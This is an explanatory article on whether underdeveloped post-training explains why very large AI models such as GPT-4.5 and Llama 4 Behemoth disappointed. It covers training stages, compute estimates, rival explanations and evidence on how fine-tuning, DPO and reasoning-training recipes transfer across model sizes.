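# Underdeveloped post-training as an explanation for disappointing releases of very large AI models

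## How large models are built, and which ones disappointed

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For several years developers improved them mainly by making them bigger. But in 2024 and 2025, some of the largest models yet trained looked weak for their size on release or were never released to the public. One explanation is that their post-training, the work developers do on a model after the first and usually largest stage of training, was underdeveloped.

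### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of data, which for the Llama 4 models came to more than 30 trillion tokens according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). A token is a word or a piece of a word (Meta's figure also covers images and video). The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the true continuation becomes more likely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how developers score these predictions. Give the model the words "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens of a text is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity:

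loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

where T is the number of tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token. At one quarter the score is 1.39, and at complete certainty it is zero, so lower is better. With logarithms to base 2 the same sum gives the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help, as Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, shows. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a "compressor". Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other methods in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this one process creates.

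Pretraining produces a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Suppose a base model is given the question "How many weekdays are there in a 31-day month that starts on a Saturday?" It might reply with a number (the correct answer is 21), or it might just as well add a second question about February, because such questions often appear in quizzes and worksheets on the web.

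Everything after this point is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If asked about the weekdays, it would now respond with something like "There are 22 weekdays in that month." This looks like an answer, but the number is wrong. Imitating good answers teaches the model what they look like, which may not be enough for a question that takes several steps.

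Preference training comes next. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) pushes the model towards the kind they rate higher. The rewards usually come from a second model trained to predict people's judgements. The weekday answer would become clearer and friendlier, perhaps with a line of explanation, but it would become correct only if the raters had noticed such errors. The effect is easiest to see in tone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) shows two replies to a user who has just failed a test. One is a numbered list of six pieces of advice, while the other, from GPT-4.5, offers a few sentences of sympathy and asks whether the user would like to talk about it or prefers a distraction.

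Reasoning training is also reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from a program that checks the answer rather than from human preferences. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the complete attempts, called rollouts, that ended in the right answer. Over many problems the model learns to work through a long chain of thought before answering. On the weekday question it would write that four full weeks use up 28 days and contain 20 weekdays, that the remaining three days are a Saturday, a Sunday and a Monday, and that the total is therefore 21. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first widely available model of this type.

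Developers do not all follow this order. For Llama 4, Meta did a light round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs less computing and learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. A recipe is the full set of such choices, covering the data, the order of steps, the mix of tasks, the learning rates and the amount of computing. Raschka, like many practitioners, says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

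### Size and compute

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total, of which 17 billion, or about 4%, are active. Some of its layers contain 128 "experts", or alternative blocks of parameters, plus one shared block, and each token goes through the shared block and only one expert. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters largely determine how much computing it takes to train and run.

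Developers count that computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would take a standard laptop 30 million years. No OpenAI model had reached that scale when GPT-5 was released in 2025.

Meta published enough about Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in that family, for a rough estimate of its training compute. It has 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six FLOP per active parameter per token. If Behemoth saw 30 trillion tokens, this gives

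6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta used 32,000 chips, each sustaining 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed, pretraining alone would take about 48 days without interruptions. Any reinforcement learning would add to that time, and it requires the model to first generate the rollouts it learns from.

### What scaling laws predict

The case for building such models rested on scaling laws, which researchers fitted to many training runs of different sizes. Du et al. (2024) describe these laws in terms of how predictable pretraining loss is from model size and the amount of data. The curve is typically a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the loss above some floor, so each increase yields a smaller absolute gain than the last. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called scaling laws "empirical regularities"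 rather than laws of the universe, though he was betting that they would continue to hold.

They do not predict scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and science that the public uses to compare models. Du and colleagues note that researchers had studied the effect of scale on such tasks much less, and that a model's size can mislead. For example, LLaMA-13B can outperform GPT-3, although it has 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and used less training compute.

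More recent evidence comes from the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o and reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. For comparison, Epoch AI's separate Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, places o3 at 147, and the record on that index rose by 11.5 points in the eleven months after o3's release. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the company's disclosure.

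Loss is still a useful measure of the base model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. A very large model can therefore match the scaling laws' predictions exactly and still do worse on benchmarks than a smaller model with better post-training. Much of the industry, however, had taken the laws to mean that more computing power and data would bring a leap in ability each time.

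### The models that disappointed

In November 2024, the press first reported that new models were improving less than expected. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that a new OpenAI model, code-named Orion, was better than its predecessors but had improved on them by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar trouble at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in a story that NDTV reprinted. Its sources said that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance targets and that in late summer it had struggled with kinds of coding questions it had not been trained on. Two of them partly blamed a shortage of coding data for training, which does not clearly point to a problem with post-training. OpenAI was still post-training Orion when the story appeared.

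Claude 3.5 Opus was the first of the large models to miss its planned release. In June 2024 Anthropic released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and promised a small model, Haiku, and the large Opus later that year. It released Haiku in October but not Opus, and by then the promise was no longer on its website. Bloomberg's sources said that Opus beat the older version in Anthropic's tests, but by less than it should have given its size and what it cost to build and run. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis disputed this, saying that the model had scaled as expected and that Anthropic had kept it back to help train Sonnet.

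Prices help explain either version. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Sonnet outperformed that Opus on a number of benchmarks. If Anthropic had released a new Opus at the old price, it would have had to justify charging five times as much for it as for the smaller Sonnet.

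OpenAI released Orion to the public as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that OpenAI had used more computing power and data for it than for any earlier release. Its post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training similar to GPT-4o's, along with some new supervision techniques, but no reasoning training. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "giant" and "expensive" in remarks that Quartz reported, and warned that it would not crush benchmarks.

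GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, ten times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output price. OpenAI was unsure from the start whether it would keep offering the model to developers. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o but trailed OpenAI's o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, in mathematics and science. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably also thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. This is an outsider's guess about OpenAI's opinion, but the company's next flagship, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate.

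Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, while the model was still in training. The company said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, and had already used it to teach the smaller Llama 4 models. Within six weeks, the Wall Street Journal reported a delay. Engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth significantly, and staff doubted that its gains over earlier versions justified a public release, according to Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the internal release date had moved from April to June and then to "fall or later".

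In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of weak internal results, and that testing had stopped after the company set up a new Superintelligence Lab. Meta never released it. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the company was preparing a different model, code-named Avocado. Behemoth is the hardest of these cases to assess from outside because the only published scores are those Meta chose to announce before training had finished.

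These models disappointed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth fell short of what their developers expected given their size and cost, if press reports are right, whereas GPT-4.5 suffered mainly by comparison with cheaper rivals. According to the same reports, all three were better than the models they were meant to succeed.

If underdeveloped post-training is the explanation, the base models behind these disappointing releases were about as strong as expected for their size, but post-training failed to bring out that strength. Developers had tuned their post-training recipes on smaller models, gave the largest ones little or no reasoning training, and found reinforcement learning slow and expensive at full size.

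## What the explanation claims and what it predicts

These post-training faults can occur separately, and each has a different fix. A model released without reasoning training needs that training, a recipe tuned on smaller models needs new experiments on the large model, and a budget that is too small requires more or better chips.

### A missing stage, a poor fit or a small budget

The claim that a model lacked reasoning training is the easiest to check, because OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 does not think before it responds. Andriy Burkov, who writes books on machine learning, made the boldest version of the claim in April 2025, and it is too strong. He wrote that without reinforcement learning for reasoning, greater size "no longer provides benefits", in a passage Willison (2025) quoted the day after Meta announced Llama 4. But OpenAI scored GPT-4.5 at 71.4% on GPQA, a test of advanced science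 questions, and GPT-4o at 53.6%, and neither had reasoning training. Burkov's claim fits Llama 4 even less well, since Meta did use reinforcement learning to train it.

Vladimir Nesov made a milder case before GPT-5 came out, in a comment on the LessWrong post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*. Nesov found GPT-4.5 very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and weak only compared with newer models. Nesov thought nobody had really seen what GPT-4.5 could do, because it was not a reasoning model and OpenAI had probably not polished it much.

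The day after GPT-4.5's launch, Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the research institute Ai2, suggested that the model's post-training was a poor fit for it. Lambert's Interconnects article *GPT-4.5* points out that GPT-4o is much smaller, so OpenAI could test changes to it much faster and post-train it better. Lambert cites informal polls in which most people preferred the latest GPT-4o's writing to GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's own testers preferred GPT-4.5 in 57% to 63% of comparisons with GPT-4o, so the evidence on style is mixed.

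Post-training can also go wrong on a smaller base model. The Information reported that the gains OpenAI published for o3 in December 2024 largely disappeared when researchers turned the model into a chat product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, a source attributed this to too little training for real conversation. OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, so the model's size cannot have been the cause.

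The budget claim is partly about hardware. Nesov guessed that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion total parameters, which at one byte each would fill 7 terabytes of memory with the weights alone. The best Nvidia machines in common use until 2025 held 1.5 terabytes, which made long reasoning practical for models of one to three trillion parameters. Nvidia's newer racks hold 13.7 terabytes, enough for the whole model, but they were only beginning to arrive in quantity. If Nesov's guess is about right, OpenAI could pretrain GPT-4.5 before it had machines suited to generating millions of long rollouts with it.

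### Epoch AI's argument about GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (26 September 2025), by Yafah Edelman, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Jaime Sevilla and Anson Ho, makes the fullest argument, which combines the unready recipe with the small budget. It tries to explain why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, when each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

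Until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Reasoning training then let developers use much more compute productively in post-training. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute and cost far less. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million.

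Epoch AI also expresses the gain as a saving. These two budgets should buy the same performance:

without reasoning training: $200 million + $2 million = $202 million

with reasoning training: $20 million + $2 million = $22 million

The cheaper model costs about a ninth as much, although both receive $2 million of post-training. The dollar amounts are only illustrative. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost somewhat less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million to train. The ratio stays the same if pretraining and post-training costs rise by the same factor.

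If $2 million of reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, then GPT-4.5 with reasoning training should match a conventional model with $2 billion of pretraining. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's, so on that assumption, GPT-4.5 gave up an advantage about as large as its whole scale-up by launching without reasoning training. A sound base model without reasoning training could therefore perform only about as well as a much cheaper reasoning model.

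Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the new reasoning training because that training takes a lot of trial and error. This is slower and more expensive with a larger model, since the model has to work through the training tasks. The training also needs high-quality tasks, which take time to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

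The saving applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

The weakest part of the explanation is the claim that the new methods were not yet mature enough for a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI infers this from what OpenAI did and has no direct evidence for it. OpenAI was already post-training Orion in November 2024, nine months before it released GPT-5, which is a long time to leave a promising base model undeveloped. The experiments may have been that slow, or OpenAI may have judged that a reasoning model of that size would cost too much to run. Epoch AI mentions the second motive in a note, but adds that OpenAI could have avoided this cost by training a smaller model to imitate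 the large one.

A chip shortage explains only part of the choice. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and the article estimates that a run at 100 times GPT-4's compute would have tied up about half of them for three months. This is a good reason not to go far beyond GPT-4.5, but it does not explain why OpenAI went below a scale it had already reached.

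Epoch AI also used its argument to forecast that OpenAI would return to large models once it learned to post-train them, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Zvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. But loss can fall because of better methods as well as more compute, and OpenAI did not plot its losses against training compute, a chart Raschka would still like to see.

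### How fast post-training could catch up

The gains were cheap only because post-training started so small, and it was growing fast. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining, it reaches 1% × 10^(t/4) after t months. With $200 million of pretraining, the budget develops as follows:

| Months | Post-training | Share of pretraining | Total |
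|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | 1% | $202 million |
| 4 | $20 million | 10% | $220 million |
| 8 | $200 million | 100% | $400 million |
| 12 | $2 billion | 1,000% | $2.2 billion |

In the first eight months, post-training compute grows a hundredfold while total training compute only doubles. The next tenfold increase in post-training multiplies the total by 5.5. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, it can hardly grow faster than total training compute. Josh You estimated that total's growth at about fourfold a year in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025).

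Josh You's article takes its tenfold rate from a single jump. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which almost certainly refers to reasoning training, and released it four months after o1. The starting ratio of reasoning training to pretraining is also uncertain. The article puts it at about 20% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. At the tenfold rate, reasoning training would match pretraining in less than three months starting from 20%, but in sixteen months starting from 0.01%. The Nvidia and Microsoft models also learned from worked examples written by other reasoning models, so their low figures may not be a good guide to OpenAI's.

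If the rate is roughly right, recipes went out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about five months after o1-preview, and the formula gives an eighteenfold increase in post-training compute over that time.

The figures also limit the budget claim to some kinds of spending. In early 2025, a $2 million reinforcement learning run cost 1% as much as pretraining a $200 million base model. Even if each rollout had cost ten times as much on the larger model, the run would have cost only 10% as much as pretraining, which OpenAI could surely have afforded. Searching for a recipe was more expensive, since a hundred trials at $2 million each would cost as much as pretraining. Once developers wanted to spend as much on post-training as on pretraining, the final run also became expensive on a large base, at $200 million compared with $20 million on a small one.

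### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a model family, such as OpenAI's GPT models. It then took a reasoning model's score, used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce that score without reasoning training, and divided this by the pretraining compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart. On GPQA, o1 performed like a GPT-4o with about nine times as much pretraining compute. The estimates for Claude ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

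Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few data points and had to guess which models belonged together, for example by treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. It also ignored other improvements in training methods, so the true gain could be larger than the estimate.

About half the gain came from letting the model think for longer when people use it. The two effects multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain gives each a factor of about 3.2. Reasoning training alone would then replace $200 million of pretraining with about $63 million, rather than the $20 million implied by the full tenfold gain. The rest of the saving is offset by higher running costs, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking. At GPT-4.5's price, a 500-token answer costs $0.075, and one 10 to 20 times as long costs $0.75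 to $1.50.

The gain also varies with the task. With its longest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mathematics competition test as on GPQA, measured in equivalent compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a creative writing test barely changed. Benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, which suit reasoning training best. The estimates also come from models much smaller than GPT-4.5, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell in 2025 whether the same factor would hold for a base model that large.

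### Rival explanations and their predictions

When Orion's troubles first became public, much of the blame fell on a shortage of training data. According to Digital Trends, The Information's November 2024 report cited a "dwindling supply of high-quality text". The report described Orion as clearly better than GPT-4 at language tasks such as summarising documents but not reliably better at coding. The next month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was having experts and AI systems create new training data because public sources were running short (Seetharaman, 2024, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*).

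Faults in the training run are another possibility. The Decoder, drawing on a later report by The Information, says that OpenAI had made changes to pretraining that worked on small models but not on larger ones. This resembles the claim about ill-fitting recipes, but because it concerns pretraining, it would mean that the base model itself was weaker than it should have been. OpenAI's engineers also described a rare bug in a basic summing function that silently produced wrong results and took extensive work to find, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the training had to be spread over several clusters of computers. Neither report establishes that these difficulties made the finished model worse.

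Others think nothing went wrong. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (2025), the blogger tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 landed on or above the resulting trend. On this view, people were disappointed because OpenAI had released so many improved models since GPT-4 that the gain from size alone was hard to see. One reader objected that post-training had become more effective between generations, so outsiders could not isolate the effect of pretraining without the base models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) similarly explains the muted response to GPT-5 by more frequent releases, not a slowdown in capabilities.

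The last rival explanation is serving cost, the expense of running a model for its users. Seetharaman reported that Orion's gains were too small to justify its running costs. Lambert likewise thought developers had scaled models a little beyond what their serving hardware could support, and called GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time". High launch prices were not new, since one version of GPT-4 cost $60 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens, not far below GPT-4.5's prices. By May 2024 OpenAI was selling GPT-4o for $5 and $15.

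These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Base-model loss | Skills that fall short | A comparable base with later post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdeveloped post-training | On trend for its compute | Mathematics, coding and other tasks with many steps | Improves greatly |
| Poorer data | Worse than trend, at least on scarce kinds of text | Those that the scarce data would have taught | Improves, with gaps in the same areas |
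| Faults in the training run | Worse than trend | Most skills, fairly evenly | Improves, but trails sound bases of the same size |
| Normal returns misread as failure | On trend | None, compared with models that had similar post-training | Improves about as much as a smaller base |
| Serving cost | On trend | None | Improves, but sells widely only when running it gets cheaper |

A post-training recipe poorly suited to a model would have somewhat different effects from a missing training stage. It could harm the model's tone and its ability to follow instructions as well as its mathematics, and adding reasoning training with the same settings might not help.

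A base model's loss can distinguish weak post-training from bad data or a faulty training run. According to Zvi, the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 put GPT-4.5 about level with GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, which is evidence against a badly damaged base model. OpenAI measured these losses on code, so a shortage of code in the training data should have raised GPT-4.5's loss. However, the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement.

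Weak coding is poor evidence by itself, because both a data shortage and a lack of reasoning training would produce it.

The most direct test is to apply later post-training to a comparable base, and GPT-5.5 comes close to that. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that it runs as fast per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and needs fewer tokens for the same coding tasks. But GPT-5.5 came more than a year after GPT-4.5, and other things besides post-training had improved in the meantime. Models with public weights give a rough idea of how much can change while the quality of the base stays fixed. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) finds that open reasoning models with the same base loss improve on the Epoch Capabilities Index 52% as fast as the best open models do overall, with a range of 35% to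 75%. Ivanov does not know whether this carries over to closed models such as OpenAI's.

Underdeveloped post-training and normal returns are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Under both, the base model is sound, and GPT-4.5 looks weak only beside models with reasoning training. If returns are normal, a large base model gains about as much from that training as a small one, and GPT-4.5 mostly suffered from bad timing. If post-training was underdeveloped, a large base model gains more, and OpenAI could have had a much better model by finishing the training.

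## Why a recipe tuned on small models can fail on a large one

Developers do most of their search for post-training recipes on small models, where trial and error takes less compute, and then apply what worked to the large model. This is safe only if the best choices stay the same as the model grows, and at several steps of post-training they change.

### Why developers do not search at full size

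Each added setting multiplies the number of runs needed to try every combination. With three values per setting, one setting takes three runs and five settings take 3^5 = 243. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the usual workaround, in which the developer searches on a small model and hopes to deduce the large model's settings from the result.

For pretraining, theory makes it fairly reliable to carry settings from small models to large ones. Developers can use the maximal update parametrisation, a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the random starting weights as a model gets wider, so that the updates in each layer stay about the same size. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also covers similar rules for depth and batch size, but finds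 that the best settings change with the length of training unless developers correct for it. For Llama 4, Meta used its own method, MetaP, and reported that settings carried over well across width, depth, batch size and number of training tokens.

Those rules apply to a model that starts from random weights. Post-training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and its response to further training depends on what it has learned. Far fewer researchers have studied whether settings carry over from small models to large ones in that case.

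Developers sometimes have enough computing power to retune a recipe on a large model. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, searched two settings of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on five models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and on three Llama models. The training used 8,454 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Even if the same search needed a hundred times as many chip-hours on a model of Behemoth's size, the 32,000 chips Meta used for pretraining would finish it in a little over a day. But DPO learns from answers that already exist. In reinforcement learning the large model has to write its own rollouts, so each trial is much slower and more expensive. Developers also have to run many trials one after another, because the result of one determines what they try next.

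### Fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, which helps as long as the examples are better than what the model would have written. For a small model, most of them are. A large base model can already answer many of the questions, and imitating an easy or mediocre answer may do little except make its output more uniform.

Uniform output is a problem for the next step, reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only what appears in the rollouts. Suppose a base model uses a correct but unusual method in 5% of its attempts at a problem. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts uses it is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. If fine-tuning on more conventional answers cuts the share to 0.5%, the chance falls to 4%. The model may still be able to use the method, but training will rarely reinforce it.

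Meta ran into this problem with Llama 4 Maverick. It found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can "over-constrain" a model, limiting its exploration during reinforcement learning and lowering its accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta used Llama models to label the fine-tuning examples by difficulty, removed the easy ones, which made up more than half the data, and trained only lightly on the rest. It did not publish scores with and without the removed data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change helped.

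### Learning rates and preference training

The DPO experiments provide the most direct evidence on how settings transfer. For each pair of answers, DPO uses the loss

loss = −ln σ(β × (gain on the better answer − gain on the worse answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of how much more probable it has become since DPO began, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the model must move to reduce the loss. To raise σ to 0.73, the two gains must differ by 25 if β is 0.04, but by 100 if β is 0.01, so a smaller β allows the model to drift further from its starting point.

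The results of DPO depend heavily on β and the learning rate. When Mahadik and colleagues tried different combinations on the 4-billion-parameter model, the version trained with the best one would win an estimated 84.5% of direct comparisons with the version trained with the worst. By comparison, DPO improved the model enough to win 73.3% of comparisons with its fine-tuned starting point. The worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO.

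The researchers also tested the same nine combinations on all five Qwen3 models and ranked the results. They compared the rankings using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. On chat benchmarks, the correlation was 0.70 between the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 among the three larger models. Every correlation between a small model and a larger one was negative, meaning that combinations that worked well on the small models tended to work badly on the larger ones. When the researchers scored chat and standard benchmarks together, the best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

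The best learning rate rose from the smallest model to the next and then fell steadily as models grew to 14 billion parameters. A developer could not have predicted the decline from the two smallest models, because the best rate rose between them.

The preference data also mattered more as the models grew. When the researchers switched datasets, the settings they had picked on the old one were still the best for the smallest model, so a test on a very small model would not have revealed a problem. But those settings were the worst of the nine for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

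Short trials on the target model worked better than copying settings from a model of similar size. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the combination of settings that ranked first after 30% of training also ranked first at the end. Running nine trials to that point and finishing only the best one takes as much compute as 9 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 3.4 full runs, instead of nine. However, early rankings predicted final rankings less well on larger models, with a correlation of 0.85 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion.

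The largest model in these experiments was tiny next to GPT-4.5, and the researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be chance. The experiments also show that settings can fail to transfer between two small models of similar size, so a new model of any size needs retuning, and large models differ mainly in that retuning them costs more.

There is similar evidence for reasoning training, though less of it. An, Xie and colleagues, who developed an open recipe called POLARIS, first tried an existing reinforcement learning recipe on the more advanced Qwen3 reasoning models. Scores improved only marginally, and in some cases fell. The team responded by choosing training tasks according to how often the model solved them.

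### The reward model

Preference training by reinforcement learning relies on a reward model, which only approximates people's judgement. If training optimises the reward model's score too strongly, the language model learns to write answers that score well but that people would not prefer. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting one fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. Other reward models learned from its judgements, and the researchers trained a language model against those. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also uses, is

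R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. This β has nothing to do with the one in DPO. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far out. A recipe that overshoots the best stopping point by that factor loses everything it gained.

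The constants depend smoothly on the size of the reward model, and larger reward models allow more training before over-optimisation. The amount of preference data also matters, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it. Gao and colleagues found only weak support for the worry that a very large language model will outgrow a reward model built for a smaller one. When they trained a larger language model against the same reward model, it gained less, but it over-optimised by about the same amount and peaked at about the same distance, though their models were small by later standards.

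The 2024 work on direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO, found that quality also rises and then falls with further optimisation when there is no separate reward model. Models with less capacity relied more on crude features such as answer length, so large models should, if anything, be less affected. Over-optimisation makes it worth checking when to stop training each new model, but it gives little reason to expect large models in particular to disappoint.

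### Task difficulty

Model size most clearly changes the effect of a recipe during reasoning training. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), learns by comparing right and wrong rollouts on the same task. If the rollouts are all right or all wrong, the task contributes nothing to the update.

Suppose the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt. With G rollouts, the chance of no learning signal is

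p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Eight rollouts of a task give no signal if they all succeed or all fail. The chance of this is 2 × 0.5^8, or about 0.8%, for a task the model solves half the time, and 0.95^8 + 0.05^8, or about 66%, for one it solves 95% of the time. The chance is also about 66% for a task it solves only 5% of the time. The table gives other values, which follow the same symmetry between hard and easy tasks.

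| Attempts the model gets right | No signal from 8 rollouts | No signal from 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% (or 20%) | 16.8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% (or 10%) | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 95% (or 5%) | 66.3% | 3.8% |
| 99% (or 1%) | 92.3% | 52.6% |

Suppose a small model solves each of a developer's tasks half the time, and a large model solves each of them 95% of the time. With eight rollouts per task, the share of tasks that give a signal drops from 99% to 34%. Some methods discard the tasks that give no signal, but only after the model has generated their rollouts. The large model therefore generates about 24 rollouts for each task that gives a signal, compared with about eight for the small model.

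The tasks that do contribute also contribute less when the model solves them most of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the size of the update from one task is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the task's G rollouts are correct. With four of eight correct, the expression equals 0.5, and with seven correct it equals 0.33. Averaged over all possible outcomes, including those with no signal, a task the model solves 95% of the time moves it about a quarter as much as one it solves 50% of the time.

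Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for a model with 8 billion parameters. With eight rollouts per group, 44% of the groups would give no signal, and with 64 rollouts, 17% would still give no signal. Real task sets contain many problems that are far too easy or far too hard, even for the model that researchers used to rate their difficulty.

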